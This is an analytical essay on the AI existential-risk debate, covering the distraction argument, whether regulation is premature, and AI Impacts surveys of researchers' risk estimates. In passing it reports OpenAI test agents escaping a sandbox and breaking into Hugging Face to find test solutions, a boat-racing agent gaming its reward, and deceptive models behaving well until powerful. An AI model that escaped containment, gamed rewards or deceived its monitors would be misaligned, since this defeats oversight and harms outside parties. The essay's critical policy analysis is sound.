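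The warnings can persuade people who choose to listen. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk that March. Nate Soares, the speaker, runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

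This was a self-selected audience. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates that Kestin and Soares cite. People may also have felt some pressure to give higher answers after an hour with the speaker, although the audience survey was anonymous. It had no question about present harms, so it cannot show whether the audience became less interested in them.

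### The press

Newspapers affect what the public and politicians think about, and Swedish opinion pages offer a small before-and-after comparison. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched for opinion pieces published between 2000 and October 2023 and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Three readers split up the articles and classified the main argument of each. Short-term risks (concrete problems such as racial bias in police facial recognition) were the main subject of 31 articles, and long-term risks (hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence) were the main subject of 11. The other 32 were not mainly about risk.

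Articles warning of short-term and long-term risks both became more common after ChatGPT's release, but those on short-term risks increased more. Politicians and academic computer scientists wrote none of the 11 long-term articles, while one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four. So present harms gained space on these pages while a few academics were warning of extinction, and the politicians who wrote there did not repeat their warnings.

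Seventy-four articles from one country are limited evidence, and the collection ends a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. One member of the team, Moa Johansson, had also taken a side in the debate by co-writing one of the 74 articles, whose title translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". A colleague classified that article to avoid a conflict of interest.

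*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), a partly automated analysis of the language in news stories, also found that talk of danger took up a larger share of AI coverage after November 2022. That increase could come from warnings about extinction or about harms such as deepfakes. The paper's finding that AI coverage grew sharply is more useful for judging the distraction argument, because almost any topic connected with AI probably got more space than before. Extinction could therefore take up a growing share of the coverage without reducing the number of articles about deepfakes.

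### What legislators and officials write

The distraction argument is ultimately about government, so official documents are better evidence than headlines. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency papers. It recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether the document set out specific measures in some detail. The table shows seven of the risks.

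| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

The risk closest to loss of control, AI pursuing its own goals, appears in fewer than 6% of the documents. That figure overstates how often extinction is discussed, because the category also includes milder misbehaviour, such as a system that scores well without doing its task. Privacy appears almost five times as often. These numbers give little support to the idea that concern about rogue AI dominates the federal agenda.

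The imbalance is smaller if we include AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that covers help with weapons, hacking and systems that copy themselves. More documents mention this than mention discrimination, and about as many discuss it in detail. But a document on dangerous capabilities may be about ordinary cybercrime or military rivals, so it would be wrong to attribute all 123 to the extinction debate.

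Critics are right that some present harms get little attention. Only two documents discuss environmental harm in detail, and seven do so for inequality and job quality. But the risk of AI pursuing its own goals gets hardly more attention, so concern about it is unlikely to explain the neglect. Hung and colleagues suggest that these harms are neglected because it is hard to agree on how to share burdens and benefits among so many affected groups.

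Their figures cannot settle the question, because they do not compare the years before 2023 with the years after. They also give a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order, and include proposals that never became law. General laws against discrimination or fraud are mostly missing, since the collection covers only documents that deal directly with AI. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents after a trial on six that human experts had also reviewed. The figures are evidence against the crudest version of the claim, that officials have stopped writing about present harms.

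*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material. The committee still would not rule out a catastrophe. Its report shows that at least some legislators heard the warnings of catastrophe and put present harms first, but it does not show how other committees spent their time.

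### Is attention a fixed sum?

The argument that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms assumes that attention is a fixed sum, which Swoboda and colleagues deny. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 100 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms, then decides to spend 30 hours on extinction. If its total stays at 100 hours, present harms lose 30. If concern about extinction raises the total to 130, present harms lose nothing, and the extra time comes from another subject, such as farm subsidies. If the total rises to 150, present harms gain 20. The argument therefore fails when talk of extinction adds at least as many hours to the total as it uses.

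Their reconstruction of the distraction argument has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, leads companies to frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

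Swoboda and colleagues dispute both premises. They ask of each effect whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. On companies' framing, for example, they argue that present failures damage a company's brand whatever its executives say about the future, and they point to Google, which took its Gemini image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. On politicians' proposals, they cite Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which addressed bias, fraud and lost jobs, and note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Against the second premise, they also argue that a danger as large as extinction gives people reason to look at many smaller problems that might lead to it.

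These replies are good, but they are stronger against one particular reconstruction of the argument than against the charge of distraction itself. A foundation might read the extinction statement and move a grant from research on surveillance to research on rogue AI. That would be distraction even if none of the four effects occurred. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible, and deny only that critics have shown much of it.

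The assumption that the total attention and money for AI risks are fixed is weakest for news coverage, which grew enormously after ChatGPT's release. It is more plausible for a foundation that has already set its annual AI budget. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to Nature and other critics, accepts that time and money are limited and that somebody has to choose how to use them. It recommends considering the risks together, so that specialists in one risk don't waste effort by ignoring the others.

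An essay in Noema warned that extinction talk could distract regulators, the public and researchers from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse, but it also made Brauner and Chan's point that work on today's problems helps against existential risks. If so, a regulator who cares only about extinction has a reason to fund that work too. The two camps would then compete only over work that doesn't serve both aims, such as research on superintelligent systems that has no use today.

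Effects on funding should be the easiest to check, because foundations and research councils publish their grants. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for organisations that work on AI ethics, along with steady or rising Google searches for the subject. This is evidence against a collapse in funding or interest, but it does not show what those organisations would have received without talk of extinction. A better test would compare funders that adopted existential risk as a cause in 2023 with similar funders that did not, to see whose grants for work on discrimination or surveillance fell. A similar comparison of parliamentary committees could use their published agendas. None of these studies makes either comparison or compares parliamentary debates before and after 2023, so they do not test the claim that extinction talk takes legislators' time and funders' money from present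 harms.

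## Is it too early to regulate for existential risk?

Rules can come too early even if the people calling for them aren't distracted, frightened or self-interested. Some AI researchers have thought existential risk too remote to plan for. Andrew Ng, who has led AI research at Google and Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in 2023 that it was premature to debate existential risk before anyone could design a system that learns as well as a cat.

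Spelled out, the prematurity argument has four premises:

1. No present AI system could cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Systems that could cause one are far off or impossible.
3. Rules written now would fit those systems badly and would burden research in the meantime.
4. There will be time to act later, when the danger is clearer.

Most of the public debate is about the first two, but they can't establish the conclusion on their own. A distant danger is a reason to wait only if it will take longer to arrive than to prepare for. And if any rule written now would be useless against the machines that eventually arrive, there would be no point in writing one even if those machines were three years away. So the argument depends mainly on how well early rules would fit and how much time there will be to prepare.

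### Present systems

Even Bengio and colleagues, who are not inclined to play the danger down, saw no immediate risk of loss of control in February 2026.

The break-in at Hugging Face five months later bears on all three of their conditions: the ability to undermine oversight, the tendency to do so and access to something important. OpenAI was testing its agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, they escaped to look for solutions to the test problems, and many of them coordinated in real time. The incident shows that present systems sometimes get around restrictions and can harm an outside company by doing so. It does not show that they could resist a shutdown for long, let alone kill everybody, and OpenAI did contain them. The first premise still holds, but by a smaller margin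 than in February.

Jerry Kaplan, the Stanford lecturer Mounk was interviewing, was unmoved. He compared extinction by AI to aliens landing tomorrow, which is conceivable but too improbable to worry about. Yet he has also suggested that something like AGI may already be here. His objection is therefore that the risk is small however capable the machines become, and it has little to do with timing. If he is right, governments will have no more reason to regulate for extinction risk in 2040 than they do now.

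### How far off are dangerous systems?

The survey critics cite most often on this point comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* reports that 76% of 475 AI researchers thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling up means training larger models with more data and computing power.

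The survey result is good evidence against the idea that AGI will arrive automatically if companies keep buying chips, but it is weak evidence about when AGI might arrive and does not support the article's headline. The researchers were judging a method, so someone who expected a new technique to produce AGI within five years could consistently have answered "very unlikely". It is also unclear what they counted as "current approaches". The survey is from early 2025, when companies were already training language models by trial and error on long problems and giving them tools to use, which some researchers might call scaling and others a new approach.

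Disagreement about what AGI means makes the dates even harder to interpret. In February 2026 a commentary in Nature argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models have broad and deep abilities and we don't expect perfection from humans before calling them intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, was unconvinced. LeCun's comparison with a cat implies another standard. Two people can therefore agree about everything today's systems can do, yet disagree about whether AGI is decades away or already here. The three conditions for loss of control don't mention AGI, and it is more useful for regulators to ask whether a system can copy itself or deceive the people who monitor it than whether it is AGI.

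Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, thinks all-powerful machines are impossible, not just a long way off. His 2025 paper in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *Artificial General Intelligence*, is subtitled "The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". As Georgia Tech summarises his case, nobody can agree on what AGI is, and AI always works towards a goal people have given it. To escape control, it would need robots to act for it and a way to maintain its power supply and infrastructure. He also argues that physical limits on machines' size and computing power rule out an all-powerful one.

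Mueller is right that physics sets a limit, but he would need to show that the limit is below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. His main example also supports people who fear loss of control. In a boat-racing video game, an AI learned to circle the course because that scored more points than winning the race. Mueller calls this a glitch in the reward structure, which programmers can fix. People who fear loss of control agree that it is a glitch, but they use similar cases to show that a machine can pursue the goal it received in a way its designers never wanted. They doubt that programmers will always notice such glitches while they can still correct the system. The designers could do so in a harmless game. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were also pursuing a goal that people had set, and the correction came after the break-in.

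Results in mathematics have made it harder to argue that advanced AI is far off. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, and in October it released hundreds of other manuscripts. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, had predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs.

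Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that many of the claimed results are correct but doubts that AGI is close. A mathematician, he thinks that the creative core of his subject is inventing concepts, and that a machine can settle a famous conjecture without inventing any. His example is Abel's proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois later explained why in terms of symmetries, and his framework transformed algebra, while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof.

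Klainerman also challenges the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better system, which then designs a better one, at an accelerating pace. Many of the shortest forecasts depend on it. He concedes that AI systems already improve parts of their own machinery, including algorithms used to train their underlying models. He compares this with attempts to make life from ordinary chemicals, where biologists have produced many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another. The analogy explains why progress on parts may not add up to a self-sustaining process, but companies can move fast without one. If engineers with AI assistants make each generation of models in half the usual time, legislators have half as long to respond, even though humans are still involved at every stage.

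In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Narayanan warned against taking Anthropic's chart as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. The chart still showed zero at the highest level of automation. He noted that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. Research may go the same way, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential work between tasks that is hard to specify.

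### Slow adoption

Narayanan also co-wrote the most developed case for slow change, "AI as Normal Technology", with Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades. They separate invention (new methods, such as language models), innovation (products built with those methods), adoption (someone's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the spread of its use through society). Most headlines are about invention, but most effects on the world, good or bad, come only with diffusion.

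They point to past and present examples of technology being slow to take effect. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electricity hardly affected productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers before it helped much. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they couldn't be allowed to crash a million times to learn. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a signal that comes too late to help detect sepsis before the doctor does.

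Narayanan and Kapoor think the same caution protects against catastrophe. Before anyone lets an AI system make important decisions, it has to perform reliably in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power, and they accept that leading models have already shown some deception. But they treat deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

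Some of the case for slow adoption has held up well. After OpenAI's October release, a columnist in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* observed that AI may solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem while his bank still can't produce a chatbot that will sort out a funds transfer. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that people who expect rapid change think a sufficiently capable system could adapt itself to each organisation and remove the obstacles to its own use, which electric motors never did. According to the same paper, current figures fit both views. People have taken up AI unusually fast, which suggests low barriers, but there is still no visible effect on the whole economy. That could mean that integration is slow, or that the effect will grow faster once firms have reorganised.

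A more serious problem with using slow diffusion to argue for slow regulation is that some catastrophes don't depend on organisations adopting AI. Slow diffusion explains why an insurance company takes ten years to rebuild its claims department, but an attacker can do harm without going through that process. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point themselves in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay. Their answer to misuse is to strengthen society's defences, which is a separate argument from the one about speed. The Hugging Face break-in also counts against their earlier claim that risks come mainly from deployment and much less from development, because these agents attacked a real company during a test, before any customer had adopted them.

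Narayanan has since added an exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture to machine-learning researchers, he said that the "normal technology" view holds unless and until there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement (Narayanan, 2026). In September he wrote that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI with no people involved, could end human control, and that it was arguably a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. Such a rule would regulate the development of a system that doesn't exist yet, so the best-known advocate of slow timelines doesn't think that every rule of this kind is premature.

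### Would rules written now fit?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about how to prepare for an industrial world, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Paul Ohm, a legal scholar who reviewed their work for Jotwell in June 2026, took this to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature, because anything done now would aim at the wrong targets.

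Ohm quotes them as saying that people will be able to prepare better once superintelligence has arrived, but the reference to superintelligence is his own bracketed substitution. The original refers to the scenario in the second part of their essay, a world of advanced AI still under human control. On their account, the time for fresh preparation therefore comes earlier than Ohm's wording suggests. Ohm does say that they object only to what they consider overly aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They support others, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, duties to report harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, partly because these would produce the knowledge that legislators now lack.

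A rule is more likely to fit badly if it relies on strong assumptions about future technology. A compute threshold relies on dangerous models needing a great deal of computing power to train. As algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper, a threshold that catches every dangerous model today may miss some in a few years, while still catching harmless ones. A duty to report serious accidents relies on much weaker assumptions. It would have made sense for steam boilers and would make sense for a superintelligent machine, provided someone survived to receive the report.

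Early rules can also burden research. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues that appeared in Noema soon after the extinction statement, gives two examples. Limits on the open release of models and training data might help to prevent a rogue AI, but they could also make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. A compulsory questionnaire on how a project might contribute to extinction would take time that scientists could spend checking whether their results are reproducible or their models biased. The limits on release seem a much larger burden than the questionnaire, which takes an afternoon, because a university laboratory that can't get hold of a powerful model can't study its faults.

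Narayanan and Kapoor add that regulation tends to make categories hard to change. If a law declares all AI in insurance "high-risk", a program that converts scanned letters into text may fall under the same rules as one that rejects claims. Their May 2026 essay argues that a restriction based on anticipated harm needs a stronger justification than one based on demonstrated harm, especially when a less restrictive alternative exists. That standard seems fair, and it gives legislators a reason to choose their early rules carefully, though not to avoid early rules altogether.

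David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem with controlling new technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, people could easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. The argument that it is too early to regulate relies on the lack of knowledge at the start and leaves out the difficulty of making changes later.

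Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's own cases show what can happen when regulators wait and when they start early. Regulators were slow to act on social media, and companies built their recommendation systems with little interference. Those systems now shape what billions of people see, and researchers still can't agree on how much harm they do, so regulators lost leverage by waiting and didn't learn much in return. American regulators started early with self-driving cars. They set standards, gathered evidence and kept the power to withdraw a company's licence, which they used against one developer, Cruise. Narayanan and Kapoor praise this approach as foresighted and light-touch. The regulators didn't have to predict how the cars would work in twenty years, because they could change their requirements as they learned.

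Waiting does not guarantee better-fitting rules either. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the draft sorted AI systems by intended use and had no special rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations. A critic can fairly say the Commission failed to foresee the most important development in the field, which was less than two years away. But because legislators already had a bill to amend, they could correct the mistake much sooner than if they had started from nothing.

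### Will there be warning?

Richards and colleagues argue that a rogue AI could not take the world by surprise. Species have driven others to extinction by competing with them for resources, hunting them or changing their environment, and in their view AI can do none of these by itself. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligent system would have reason to get rid of people only after somebody had automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data-centre construction and the logistics connecting them. Each major step towards this would give people a chance to see the danger growing and intervene. Robotics is also advancing much more slowly than software. If governments began to build autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction, that would be the time to raise the alarm, and such weapons would be dangerous with or without superintelligence.

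The argument works against stories in which a program becomes superintelligent and kills everyone almost immediately. But it relies on the AI wanting to survive and understanding what it needs. A system that pursued some other goal, or one that helped a terrorist design a pathogen, could cause a catastrophe without running any power stations. Richards and colleagues accept that misuse could kill a great many people, but consider it a different problem. Their checkpoints also offer little protection against permanent disempowerment, in which people keep maintaining the machines but no longer decide their purpose.

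Checkpoints also require someone to track overall progress in automation and someone with the legal power to stop the next step when its owner wants to go ahead. Automating ports, mines and chip factories is profitable, so different companies in different countries will do it in different years. If no government can monitor the total or intervene, the checkpoints will pass like any other investment decision. People who find Richards and colleagues persuasive therefore have a reason to support monitoring and reporting duties well before the danger appears.

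Narayanan and Kapoor expect clearer knowledge later for a different reason. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements ruled out a collision. But astronomers knew when the asteroid might hit, while nobody knows when AI might cause a catastrophe. Astronomers could also study the asteroid without bringing it closer, while AI researchers learn how dangerous advanced systems are largely by building more advanced ones.

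Some opportunities may also disappear while people wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers what would happen if AI packed a century of technological progress into a decade, warns that some problems can only be addressed early, so society can't leave every problem for superintelligent AI to solve. For example, it is easier to agree on how to share control of a technology before anybody has it than after one company or country does.

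### Counting back from the danger

Legislation can take years to reach enforcement. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, a little over three years after the Commission proposed it. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, about five years after the first proposal. The general-purpose provisions themselves took less time, because legislators added them to a bill that was already under consideration.

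Suppose that AI capable of causing a catastrophe has an even chance of arriving by 2042, and that a law takes five years to put in place. A government that waits until 2037 to propose the law accepts a 50% chance that the AI will arrive first.

A cautious government would plan for an earlier date. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed nearly 3,000 machine-learning researchers about high-level machine intelligence, its term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey put the chance of such machines at 10% by 2027, 25% by the early 2030s and 50% by 2047, with the last two figures reported in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Combining those answers with a five-year delay gives the following chances that the machines arrive before the rules.

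| Year of first proposal | Rules enforceable in about | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2027 | 10% |
| 2026 to 2028 | Early 2030s | 25% |
| 2042 | 2047 | 50% |

Legislators would have had to start in 2022, before ChatGPT and both of the famous open letters, to keep the risk of being late to 10%. A proposal made in late 2026 already has roughly a one in four chance of being late. If these forecasts are anywhere near right, the claim that there will be time later is the weakest of the four premises, and it is weak even for someone who expects the machines to take another twenty years.

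The calculation rests on uncertain assumptions. A catastrophe may not require machines that outperform people at every task, in which case the danger would arrive earlier than forecast. Such machines may also be harmless, or forecasters may be bad at predicting when they will be built. The five-year figure comes from one law in a union of 27 countries. A frightened legislature can move much faster, though it will probably write a worse law. A government could shorten the delay in advance by hiring people who understand the technology and giving them the right to inspect it, so that only a rule needs amending when the evidence changes.

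Some of those who warn of existential risk think there is far less time than these dates imply. Geoffrey Hinton has said that Congress has "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that what humanity does over the next year will matter greatly. If they are right, a law on the European timetable would come about four years too late, and only powers that governments already have or can create within months would help.

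## What probability of catastrophe do AI researchers give?

In December 2024, about half of the AI researchers who answered a large survey put the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 10% or more. The average answer was 18%. The survey is part of a series that people who warn about AI often cite. Critics object to the wording, the organisers and the fact that most researchers don't reply.

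AI Impacts, which produced the 2047 forecast for high-level machine intelligence, has run the survey four times, each time under its lead researcher, Katja Grace. In October 2025 she answered the main criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her answers cover the 2023 survey because the 2024 results did not come out until September 2026.

### The four surveys

AI Impacts sent the first two surveys to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. It writes to every author whose address it can find, so nobody at AI Impacts decides who counts as an expert. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it has kept the questions almost the same since 2016, so the results can be compared across years.

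In the oldest question about catastrophe (the five-outcome question in the table below), respondents suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The newer questions ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in what comes before or after that phrase:

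- The general question asks about "future AI advances causing" it.
- The loss-of-control question asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it.
- The 100-year question is the general question with "within the next 100 years" added.

| Survey | Invited | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 (a little over 20%) | Five-outcome 5% | – | – |
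| 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 (about 17%) | Five-outcome 5%, general 5%, loss of control 10% | – | – |
| October 2023 | About 20,000 authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | Five-outcome 5%, general 5%, loss of control 10%, 100-year 5% | General 16.2% | 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question |
| December 2024 | 19,874 addresses of authors at six venues | 2,052 (10%), of whom 1,580 analysed | General 10% | General 18.3% | 51%, newer questions combined |

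The 2016 median comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the 2023 shares from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site. SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, reports the same median and a mean of 18%. AI Impacts left 472 respondents out of the 2024 analysis because it had invited them by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 survey the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the group's 2023 survey had over a thousand more respondents.

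Each respondent sees only one of the three newer questions, chosen at random, which is why only 1,321 people answered the general one in 2023. At least 95% of respondents answered the five-outcome question, and at least 95% answered one of the other three. Some readers mistakenly took the small numbers to mean that most researchers had skipped the subject.

### What the probability covers

The survey question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so headlines about the 2023 results were wrong to say that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. A researcher who fears a permanent dictatorship that rules through AI could answer 10% while thinking extinction almost impossible. Grace lists this as one of the survey's main weaknesses. Some respondents wrote in catastrophes other than extinction, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability.

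The general question also doesn't specify a cause or a date. A catastrophe would count whether it came from misuse or loss of control, and whether it happened in 2030 or 2300. A government would therefore learn little from the answers about which cause to guard against.

In the five-outcome question, an "extremely bad" outcome need not be permanent. Respondents also have to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, so their answers are conditional on that. Someone who answers 5%, and thinks there is a 60% chance that anyone ever builds such machines, puts the overall risk from them at 3%.

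Researchers who see a substantial chance of catastrophe may still expect AI to turn out well. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought that high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

### Mean and median

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Most researchers give low probabilities and a minority give very high ones. The high answers raise the mean but hardly affect the median.

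Suppose eleven researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 40 and 80%. The median is the sixth answer, 5%. The mean is 16.3%, and the two highest answers account for two thirds of it. The real results of 2023 were similar, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on the general question.

The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean depends more on how many respondents are very worried, so neither figure represents the view of AI researchers as a whole. In 2024, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%, and their answers contributed at least 6.5 percentage points to a mean of 18.2% across the three newer questions.

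Medians can also mislead when people divide 100% among several outcomes. The 2016 medians were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad, which add up to only 80%. This can happen even if every respondent's answers added up to 100%, because the median for each outcome can come from a different respondent.

### Did researchers become more worried?

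The median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points.

Both can happen because people like round numbers. Few answer 7% or 8%, so the median tends to stay at 5% until about half of respondents give 10% or more, and then it jumps. In the example above, if the sixth researcher changes her answer from 5% to 10%, the median doubles and the mean goes from 16.3% to 16.7%. In the real survey, with the three newer questions combined, 51% of the 2024 respondents gave at least 10%. If slightly fewer had, the headline figure would probably have been 5% again.

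The response rate also fell from 15% to 10% between the two surveys, so a change in who answered may explain part of the small rise. It's safer to say that concern held steady or grew a little than that it doubled.

The 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the break-in at Hugging Face by a year and a half. There is little newer evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports, in Romanian, that in early October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% did not find it plausible at all. Still, almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. These answers can't be compared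 with those AI Impacts collected, because someone can find a major risk "very plausible" and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

### How wording changes the answers

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Yet in 2023 the median answer was 10% to the question about loss of control and 5% to the general question. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions. People often find an event more believable when it comes with a cause, which may explain the higher median. The gap probably looks bigger than it is because people tend to answer 5% or 10%.

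The forecasts of when AI will arrive depend even more on the wording. In 2024, respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but an even chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. This 56-year gap is hard to reconcile with the definition of high-level machine intelligence, which is that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The gap was also large in earlier surveys, at 69 years in 2023 and 105 years in 2022. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why it is so large, though differences in definitions and question wording may partly explain it. Politicians could therefore cite the same survey accurately to argue either for waiting or for acting quickly.

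Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, thinks the wording of the questions biases the answers towards alarm. He was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading them. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objected that some required respondents to assume that somebody will build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts.

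His second point is right about the five-outcome question, but the other three questions don't make that assumption, and their medians are at least as high. In reply to the more general charge, Grace points out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction, and that the three newer questions come at the end. She also asks about extinction in several ways because she knows the wording matters.

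That reply is good but incomplete. All the versions mention extinction, so comparing them can't show what researchers would say unprompted. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question in a separate survey, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since a person can put a 10% chance on a catastrophe and still worry mostly about something else.

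Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that it encourages speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or when. But the loss-of-control question, which does name a cause, gets higher answers than the general question, and we would expect lower ones if vagueness were inflating the answers. In 2016 AI Impacts also asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, was broadly correct. Only 29% of respondents thought this more likely than not, and 50% thought it unlikely. Van Erven's complaint still has some force, because two people who answer 10% may be imagining different kinds of AI.

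People may also say 5% when they mean something tiny. In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning (a 1-in-300,000 chance), and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

AI Impacts has several answers to this. A researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001%, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many others answered 10% or 50%, which can hardly be mistaken attempts to enter a tiny number. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more chances to compare it with other rare events, gave similar or slightly higher answers than the rest. Grace adds that, as far as she knows, nobody has reproduced the effect. Her points make it unlikely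 that the median is a mistake about percentages, but they don't show that researchers would give the same number however the question was asked.

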